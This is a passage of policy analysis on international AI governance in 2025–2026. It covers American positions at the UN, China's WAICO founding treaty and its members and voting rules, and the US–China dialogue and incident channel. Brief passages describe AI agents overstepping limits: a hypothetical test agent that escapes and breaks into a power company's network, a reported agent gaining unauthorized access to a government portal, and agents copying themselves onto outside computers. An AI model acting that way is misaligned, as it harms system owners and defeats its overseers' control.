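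The United States was more selective about binding rules. It wanted allies to adopt compulsory export controls, and in the Action Plan it called for other countries to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It also spoke of enforcing a treaty on biological weapons. But it proposed no binding international rule on how American companies train, test or release frontier models. Powerful states commonly prefer rules that mostly restrict others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of the same preference, but the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted disarmament talks and regular reviews in return.

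Deals between two governments remained possible, even with China, although Vance's warning in Paris about adversaries had suggested otherwise. The Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported that when the administration launched Pax Silica, Helberg was also defending its decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China. In September 2026, Trump agreed to the incident channel with Xi. A deal between two governments needs no international staff and no vote by other countries. An American draft in these years would probably not have relied on a permanent body, so the parties would have had to check on one another and settle disputes about the wording themselves.

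### The reasons and the replies

The administration's main argument was that regulation would slow a technology with enormous benefits. Kratsios added at the Security Council that broad regulation encourages centralization and so makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He dismissed "so-called existential risk" as one of several ideological fixations.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied that regulation would stay with sovereign states, NBC News reported. That accurately describes the panel and the Dialogue, and it makes the charge of overreach look weak. It describes the UN's ambitions less accurately, since Guterres had asked for global regulatory frameworks in the same meeting. Kratsios's remark on existential risk was also hard to reconcile with his own government's plan, in which the White House accepted that frontier models might soon help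 people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and ordered tests for these dangers. A country can run such tests alone, but it cannot learn from them what a model built in another country can do.

Officials also feared censorship. In Paris, Vance promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and prevent its use for authoritarian censorship. The sovereignty clause in China's Global AI Governance Initiative gave this fear some basis. But the Paris statement and the UN panel's terms contained no such clause, so the fear was a better reason to contest China's wording than to reject those texts. Trump's order against "woke AI" also set political conditions for models the US government buys, which made it harder for American diplomats to present their approach as neutral.

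The fear that rivals would capture international bodies was more justified. Whoever sends the most engineers and proposals to standards committees gains influence there, and Chinese firms had invested heavily in them. The Action Plan reasonably called for the United States to take part and argue its case. The administration followed this approach less at the UN, where it attacked the panel as an institution instead of trying to shape its methods. Britain supported the appointments and urged the experts to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreement. This gave Britain some chance of influencing the panel's reports.

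### What carried over from Biden

Michael Depp wrote in the CNAS commentary that the Action Plan's criticism of international bodies had "effectively been the U.S. position for some time". He noted that under earlier presidents the United States had also distrusted UN bodies that might make enforceable rules, especially on autonomous weapons. Its own proposals had included "vague codes of conduct" such as the 2023 declaration on military AI.

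Other policies also continued from Biden to Trump. Biden never proposed a global AI authority, and both presidents used controls on chips to hold back China, although Trump relaxed them for some products. Trump's officials kept the government's AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and assigned it to test frontier models for national security threats. Pax Silica also resembles the military declaration. In both cases, American officials wrote a non-binding text that suited existing policy, signed up friendly governments first and went ahead without China.

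Depp concluded that the change was more in rhetoric than in policy. That was a fair reading in July 2025, but it fits the following months less well. Biden's diplomats had negotiated their UN resolution with other governments and then co-sponsored China's. Trump's diplomats forced a vote on a list of scientists that most of their allies were ready to approve. Third states had reason to doubt American promises under either president, but under Biden they could at least change the text of the American resolution.

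## 2025 to 2026: China founds the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it complained that too many international bodies were trying to regulate AI. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Within a year WAICO had a founding treaty and 29 signatories. Neither the United States nor China had led the drafting of an AI treaty before, so WAICO's founding treaty is the best evidence of what China writes when it leads the drafting.

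### From a speech to a treaty

Li made the proposal at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. Chinese officials called the new body a "useful supplement" to the UN, which was to remain the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

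The conference released a thirteen-point plan the same day. The English text, in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good". Most of the plan is about spreading the technology through data centres, shared data, open-source software and training. It goes a little further on safety than China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, because governments would share information about AI threats and coordinate their emergency responses. Trump and Xi agreed to something similar through their incident channel fourteen months later. But the plan has no deadlines and does not define which threats governments would have to report. Some Chinese scholars still treat it as a turning point. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report, uses it as the starting date for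 a survey of the field.

Xi took up the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. Trump had met him in Busan two days earlier and flown home, so he was absent when Xi called for a world AI body. In June 2026 the Chinese government said it was speeding up preparations and invited all countries to join, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that officials presented the project as a response to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, which wanted help closing the gap in AI.

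Before the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, no government had formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Several other countries sent senior officials, including the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It is not clear how much the other 28 governments changed the Chinese draft, because the bargaining over WAICO was not public. By contrast, historians can follow Mexico's amendments to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty almost clause by clause.

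### What the agreement contains

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop AI with people at the centre and make it available to all
- to expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment"
- to narrow the gap in access to AI
- to address the risks of AI collectively while promoting AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy"

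Some of this wording had already appeared in the 2024 UN resolutions. The founding treaty of the Chinese-led organization, which the United States has not joined, uses the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", to which China has added "ethical".

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and tasks it with matching countries that need AI products with countries that supply them, helping members build their skills, and encouraging joint research and open-source software. WAICO is also to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards first among the main functions.

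None of these functions involves inspecting a laboratory, a data centre or a company. It is less certain whether WAICO could adopt binding rules. Magliveras thinks it might issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and argues that this would matter because nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. But an international organization can bind its members only as far as they have agreed, and "align", "coordinate" and "share best practices" describe the work of an advisory body. A member that disliked a rule could also leave on one year's notice.

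The agreement sets up a Council of all members and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The full Council meets once a year and considers fair regional representation when electing its chair. Its quorum is two-thirds of the members, and it tries to decide by consensus. If consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision, and nothing in this procedure gives China a veto. If all 29 original signatories belonged, 20 would have to attend and 14 could carry a decision. With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18. In either case, fewer than half the members could pass a measure over the objections of a minority of those present.

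China's advantage is timing, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications and the members who have ratified by then will make up the first Council. Magliveras warns that with three members, two would form a quorum and a single vote could carry a decision. That is right only if the second member abstains, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds. The general worry is still sound, because a handful of early members could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, set the scale of contributions and approve later applicants. Governments that ratify in 2028 would find all this settled, much as states that accede to a treaty find its articles settled.

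Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes, including a special one for the poorest. The Council may also consider each member's stage of development. WAICO can earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, other organizations, companies and individuals, but the Council must approve each gift, and gifts may not distort WAICO's aims. A Chinese AI company could apparently pay for a programme on technical standards if enough members agreed.

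WAICO is not a UN agency and does not answer to the General Assembly, but its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to seeking "convergence" with UN work on AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. WAICO could do this and still work with the UN, because a outside body whose members usually vote together could arrive at UN meetings with a position already agreed. Magliveras notes a suggestion that China will use WAICO in this way.

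### Who signed

The list of members comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. SESEC counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
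| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Most of the eight countries that signed later did so through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

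China is the only member that builds frontier AI, though Russian and Brazilian companies train less capable language models. Malaysia has become a major location for data centres, many of them foreign-owned. Indonesia, Vietnam, South Africa and Kazakhstan have growing AI industries that run mainly on imported chips. Kazakhstan also has a minister for AI, who signed the agreement. Most other members, such as Lesotho and Laos, use AI built by foreign companies.

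SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. More than a third of those people live in China, and few of the members are rich countries or makers of AI. No G7 or EU country is a member. South Korea and Taiwan, which together with the Netherlands supply much of the equipment and many of the components for advanced chips, are also absent. Taiwan could hardly have joined, since China does not recognize it as a state. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines did not sign, although most other Southeast Asian countries did.

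The absences among developing countries matter more, because WAICO was meant for them. Three of the ten full members of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, are not among the 37 signatories: India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Nigeria has not signed either, although it and Egypt were among the first sponsors of China's 2024 UN resolution. More than 140 states eventually sponsored that resolution, which cost them nothing, while the WAICO treaty requires annual dues. Many governments also sent representatives to Shanghai without signing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations at the conference that opened the day after the ceremony.

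On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua report from three days later (曹 and 孙, 2026), quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first country to ratify and that more were welcome to join. Two more ratifications would bring the agreement into force.

China went from signature to ratification in under four months. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), presents this speed as proof of commitment and argues that the governance of AI cannot wait. The comparison with Washington favours China, since Biden signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and never ratified it. But ratification was easy for China, because its legislature does not refuse treaties that the leadership has signed, and this one required no change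 to Chinese law or to the conduct of any Chinese company.

### Guterres in Shanghai

António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. His remarks were close to Li's warning of the year before, and they gave China a sign that the head of the UN did not regard the new body as a rival.

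Guterres's presence mattered less than a formal tie to the UN would have, because he had no power to commit UN members. His argument can also be used against China, since it is one of the handful he referred to. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan was warmer, praising China's leadership, and thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

Xi said at the conference that China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. It would also work with the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN and other regional bodies to set up centres for applying AI, and bring its "Mazu" early weather warning system to 30 countries, according to China Economic Review.

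Flood warnings benefit a country that lacks them, and a minister can explain them to voters. The training offer is smaller than it sounds, because 5,000 places over five years, spread evenly across some 130 developing countries, come to fewer than eight per country each year. The listed pledges also include no advanced chips or computing power, which poorer countries lack most. China itself is short of these because of American export controls. The Chinese government made these promises itself, and it can keep or drop them whatever the WAICO Council decides.

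### How outsiders read it

The United States rejected global AI governance without distinguishing between a regulator and a group that arranges training, so it left little room for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and gave up any chance to influence its text. American export packages compete with WAICO for many of the same customers, but WAICO gives those customers a vote.

Europeans who study the subject have been more curious than hostile. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart, aimed at developing countries, to the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD. It compares the pattern with the Belt and Road and leaves open whether members will have influence or just adopt Chinese-led standards. The concern is reasonable, because in a body that both matches buyers with suppliers and coordinates technical standards, the one large supplier will usually bring the most detailed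 proposals. A ministry that has already bought Chinese systems will also have reason to vote for standards those systems meet.

Magliveras sees WAICO as a newcomer trying to usurp a job the UN has failed to do. He expects that the European Union will never want to join, if only because it has its own AI Act. That reason seems weak on its own, because China has extensive AI rules too, and an organization without binding rules would not conflict with either set. European governments more likely see little to gain from a body that offers training they do not need, and think joining could harm their relations with the United States.

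In India, Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the 2025 proposal as a counterweight to Western rule-making on AI. India has a disputed border with China and wants to speak for developing countries itself, so it has reasons to be wary of the proposal even if it might otherwise welcome such a counterweight. It hosted the world's main AI summit in New Delhi five months before WAICO's founding. Without India, China cannot easily claim to be drafting for the Global South as a whole.

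Chinese writers tend to describe the same divisions as the reason for founding WAICO. Xu (2025), a Beijing commentator for state television, placed the proposal in the context of "deepening fractures across the global technology landscape", and 经济日报 (Economic Daily) complains that governance is fragmented and developing countries are badly under-represented. The complaint about representation is accurate. Few of WAICO's members took part in the Bletchley process, and only Kenya belonged to the network of AI safety institutes when it first met. The complaint about fragmentation is harder to reconcile with what China did, since a new organization without most of the world's AI producers adds to the fragmentation.

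### The bank that America's allies joined

China has founded an international organization against American wishes before, and that one drew a much wider membership. Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013. The Obama administration questioned its lending standards and urged allies not to join. The 21 governments that signed the first memorandum in October 2014 were all Asian. In March 2015, Britain said it would join. An American official complained to the Financial Times of Britain's "constant accommodation" of China, but France, Germany and Italy followed within days, and Australia and South Korea soon after. The bank began with 57 founding members and now has more than a hundred members, though the United States and Japan have never joined.

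Money was a large part of the reason. The bank had planned capital of 100 billion dollars, and rich members could hope for contracts and influence over how it lent. China also set a deadline of 31 March 2015 for becoming a founder, so countries that waited risked missing the chance. China reassured doubters by borrowing from the institutions the bank was supposed to rival. A retired World Bank lawyer, Natalie Lichtenstein, helped to draft the charter, and the bank adopted environmental and lending rules that Western governments recognized. China kept about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 75 per cent. Members accepted this because China was putting in the most money.

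WAICO's terms are more equal on paper than the AIIB's, but it has attracted fewer states. Despite its rivalry with China, India became the AIIB's second-largest shareholder and largest borrower, but it has stayed out of WAICO. So distrust of Beijing is not enough to keep a government away if the offer is good, and a few thousand training places are a weaker offer than a development bank. American pressure probably also counts for more now. In 2015 Washington could object but had little to withhold from a country that joined the bank. In 2026 it decides who may buy the best AI chips, which matters to governments planning large data centres. However, the AIIB also took time to gain its wider membership. Its European members joined about seventeen months after Xi's proposal, when they saw that others would go ahead without them.

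### The rules China left at home

China's domestic rules give it more material for a detailed AI treaty than WAICO's text suggests. Since 2022 it has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Since August 2023 it has also required providers of generative AI with such influence to pass a security assessment, and hundreds of services have registered. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law that mentions AI by name followed in January 2026. Chinese officials therefore have practice in writing definitions, deciding which companies a rule covers and finding out where it fails. They can also point to working rules when another delegation calls a proposal impractical. The United States has no comparable federal law.

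The 2023 measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could run a dangerous frontier system internally for months before the assessment applied. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content. China's technical authorities discussed the loss of human control over AI in a September 2025 safety framework, but the framework is only guidance.

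The WAICO agreement reflects hardly any of this experience. It does not require anyone to register models, test them before release or label their output. Critics can fairly say that when China was free to write the treaty it wanted, it wrote one about trade, training and standards, with safety as one of four purposes. The membership supports the same criticism, since nearly all of the companies whose models could cause a catastrophe are American or Chinese, and of the two countries only China is a member.

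A good reply to this is that restrictions on frontier models would have bound Chinese companies and left their American rivals free. No government would draft such an agreement, and the United States did not do so in its military declaration or in Pax Silica. China's omission of these restrictions from a treaty with Laos and Lesotho is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept in one with the United States.

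The reply is weaker for incident reporting. A duty to report serious AI failures would not have slowed any Chinese company's research, and members that buy AI from abroad would have benefited from knowing when it fails. China's July 2025 action plan asked governments to share information about threats, but Article 3 does not include this among WAICO's functions. WAICO could fix this without an amendment, because the Council can set up working groups and the fourth purpose already covers risks. The Council can also admit non-members as observers, which might one day make WAICO a forum for a text the United States had helped to write. If China proposed a working group on incidents at the first Council session, that would be better evidence of its interest in frontier safety than anything in the founding text.

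## May to December 2026: the US–China AI dialogue

While recruiting members for WAICO, China was also negotiating with the United States, the only other country whose companies build the most capable models. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. So far they have produced three nearly identical sentences, which each government published separately, and a few other understandings that only one side has described.

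### An agreement to talk

On 19 May, shortly after Trump's visit to Beijing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. These would be the first formal AI talks between the two governments since Geneva in 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo said the two "leading AI powers" should promote the technology and improve its governance, but he gave no date or agenda. He was answering a reporter's question, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

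American officials put more emphasis on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorists. Anthropic had given them an example in April with Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first let only selected organizations use it. A gang with such a model could attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, as neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons.

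China would probably give up more than the United States by promising to withhold such models. American companies mostly sell access to their best models and can cut off a customer. Chinese companies release many of theirs for anyone to download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI. If a Chinese model reached the level of Mythos, its developer could keep it from criminals only by not offering it for download.

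### New York, 20 September

The first session took place four months later. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. The bank lent them rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

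Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. Nikkei had reported earlier in the month that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

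China's first account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave the subject one sentence and left out the American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad". On 24 September the Chinese Commerce Ministry described the session as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

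Moving AI into the trade talks put different officials in charge of it. In Geneva, White House security staff and American diplomats had met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. In New York, the two governments sent their most senior economic negotiators, who were already holding their eighth round of trade consultations. These officials can reach their presidents and are used to closing deals, which helps explain why China accepted an American proposal within a week. They are less suited to deciding which AI model failures another government needs to know about. They also have tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths to settle, and could treat a promise about AI as one more item to trade.

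### Two versions of three sentences

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. Public warnings about AI had made both governments suspicious shortly before the visit. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). At the White House, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". He also urged keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

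The White House published the American list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China published its own list the next day, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces it in full. Each list has three sentences on AI.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
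|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | "The two countries established" them | "The two sides agree on the establishment" of them |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
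| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Officials almost certainly agreed on this wording before the summit ended. The two governments took more care to publish the same thing on AI than on other subjects, where their lists match less closely. The White House announced Chinese purchases of American coal and further work on rare-earth supplies, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but neither is among China's eight points.

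The first difference in the table matters little, because both governments promised a "next exchange" and so apparently counted New York as the first. The difference over dates gave Washington slightly more room, since it could have met its deadline before November.

The difference over names is more awkward. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the two versions probably cover the same systems. But most specialists reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might go unused for years, whereas one for "AI incidents" could cover a faulty chatbot. Lawyers writing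 a binding agreement would have to choose one term and define it.

The two governments wanted to talk to each other, but within days they disagreed about whether the results should lead to anything wider. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Beijing, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that the UN should remain the "main channel" and that talks with Washington were one important pathway (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

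### How the incident channel might work

The channel is meant to keep accidents from escalating. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and may conclude that the US government ordered it. If Washington quickly explains that it was an accident and describes how to stop the agent, China has less reason to retaliate. A similar incident occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a government portal in Australia, which is friendlier to the United States than China is.

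The governments have published only two details about the channel, that it will be bilateral and that it will deal with AI incidents. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described it as a direct line for warnings of serious incidents. Neither government has published a definition of an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what kind of notice each would give the other.

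The American proposal in New York at least implied a threshold, because it covered incidents serious enough to be national security events. But the two countries could apply that test differently, because Chinese law defines national security broadly enough to include political and cultural matters. Beijing might want a warning about a chatbot that spreads political rumours in Chinese, which Washington would probably consider a complaint about free speech. A list of examples would help more than a general phrase. It could include an agent that copies itself onto outside computers, an unauthorized intrusion into a power grid or the theft of a frontier model.

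Neither published text identifies the office that will run the channel. Treasury negotiated it for the United States, but Treasury officials could not judge whether a company had shut down a runaway agent. Both governments would need someone with technical training, and a translator who knew the subject, available at any hour.

Nothing the two governments have published requires them to send or answer a warning. This is a practical worry because China has left American calls unanswered before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. A government may also prefer not to send a warning when the incident is its own fault, since the warning could reveal how capable a secret model is or how poorly a company guards it. Governments can pass on only what they know, so the channel also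 depends on companies reporting their failures to their own governments.

A state that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the recipient would need evidence, such as records of the agent's activity, before believing the message. If the channel became routine, officials might also read silence as a sign of a deliberate attack when the other side had not yet noticed anything wrong.

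Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. The American and Soviet governments set it up in 1963 through a signed memorandum with a technical annex. They specified a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup, and each promised to keep the link running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line opened about ten weeks after they signed. By contrast, the published agreement on the AI channel is one sentence long, and almost seven weeks after the Washington summit Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

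According to China's list, the US and Chinese militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the two governments promised no similar document for AI.

### The days before Shenzhen

In his November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a group that promotes ties between the two countries, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two governments to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned that the governments should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

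Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power they could not buy. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The timing also had a domestic cause. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, and the administration was trying to close loopholes in its chip rules. China denied the spying allegation.

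### What Trump rejected at the APEC summit

On 19 November, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group that AI is "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements," according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool notes. He added that the United States had to manage those elements carefully.

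News reports differ on one word in Trump's next sentence. IANS quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" that would control and stifle the technology. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) says he rejected "globalist" efforts to regulate it. Anadolu's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), also has "globalist regulation".

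The difference matters for a future agreement with China because a president who opposed only "globalist" regulation could still accept strict rules written with Xi, while one who opposed all "robust" regulation would oppose those too. Trump more likely said "globalist". Two news agencies reported that word, and a listener could confuse it with "robust". The administration had also used it before, when Kratsios rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for the technology in September, as Stan reported.

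### The source of "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). News reports afterwards said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC that day. In its account, which may have been translated into another language and back, Trump said both men thought at least minimum guardrails were a good idea but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports more briefly that Trump said they had agreed that guardrails were good.

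The phrase therefore describes Trump's impression of a conversation, though it still marks a change from his reluctance in September. But two governments can agree that guardrails are good without agreeing on any specific one.

The phrase does not appear in Xi's remarks as Xiong (2026) reported them for Xinhua in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The quoted words come from China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Xinhua also reported that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", so the two presidents were still using different names for the subject.

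### A military understanding from one side

Bessent made the most significant claim the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this a major achievement of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

He described the understanding in three ways. His first version covered "any" military decision that AI makes, which would include a drone choosing between two routes. He then said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without "a human being involved". The later versions are much narrower. A general could meet the last condition by ordering an operation and leaving every choice of target to software. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because a soldier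 who approves fifty machine-generated targets in a few minutes is involved but not necessarily in control.

China's published account does not confirm the understanding. Xi's sentence on human control could apply to weapons or equally to hospital software, and Xiong's report does not mention military AI. Bessent may have taken Xi's general principle for a military commitment, or the presidents may have discussed weapons in a part of the meeting that China chose not to publicize. Bessent's wording does not settle which. He referred to what "it says that both sides agree", as if reading from a text, but neither government appears to have published one. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

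The 2024 nuclear statement covered less than the 2026 understanding but was better documented, because both governments published it. China could easily confirm the understanding with one sentence on its foreign ministry's website. Until it does, other governments cannot know whether China accepts the understanding, and they cannot be asked to join it.

Trump and Xi had an obvious opportunity to publish something that same day, when they met President Vladimir Putin of Russia and the three issued a four-point joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces the text. The leaders called for UN reform, a larger supply of fuel and limits on international courts, affirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI, although a sentence on human control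 of nuclear weapons would have fitted naturally into the last point, and the United States and China had already accepted one in 2024. Russia may have objected, or nobody may have proposed it. Putin himself said the declaration set no ambitious goals, so high standards for the text do not explain the omission.

### Whether the November exchange took place

In September China promised that the next exchange would take place "in November". The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, so the two governments could say that they kept the promise. It is less clear whether officials held a working session of the dialogue, as there appears to be no public report of one up to 6 December.

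The presidents' conversation most likely took the place of a separate session between AI officials. Neither government has mentioned such a session, and one of them probably would have, because both have been quick to publicize progress on trade. The new Board of Trade, which is to choose goods for lower tariffs, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Ng reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced this within a week and said a working group on agriculture would follow. Silence alone is weak evidence, though, since the two countries negotiated their 2014 climate targets for nine months without a leak.

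This would be a setback for anyone hoping for a common text. Two presidents cannot settle the definition of an incident in an hour-long meeting that also covers Taiwan, Iran and soybeans. Officials have to do that work, and the dialogue has had one known working session so far, as part of a trade negotiation.

### Chips for safety

China has wanted to discuss chip controls whenever the two governments have talked about AI. In New York, Greer said the talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc described these controls as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

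The argument for a trade is that Washington has little else to offer. It would like Beijing to report embarrassing accidents, disclose how it tests models and perhaps one day accept limits on them. Each step carries some risk for China, and governments usually expect something in return for taking risks. What China's AI companies lack most is American chips. If the United States withholds them and refuses to discuss the matter, China may reasonably see safety talks as a second way to slow it down, by restricting what it does with the hardware it has.

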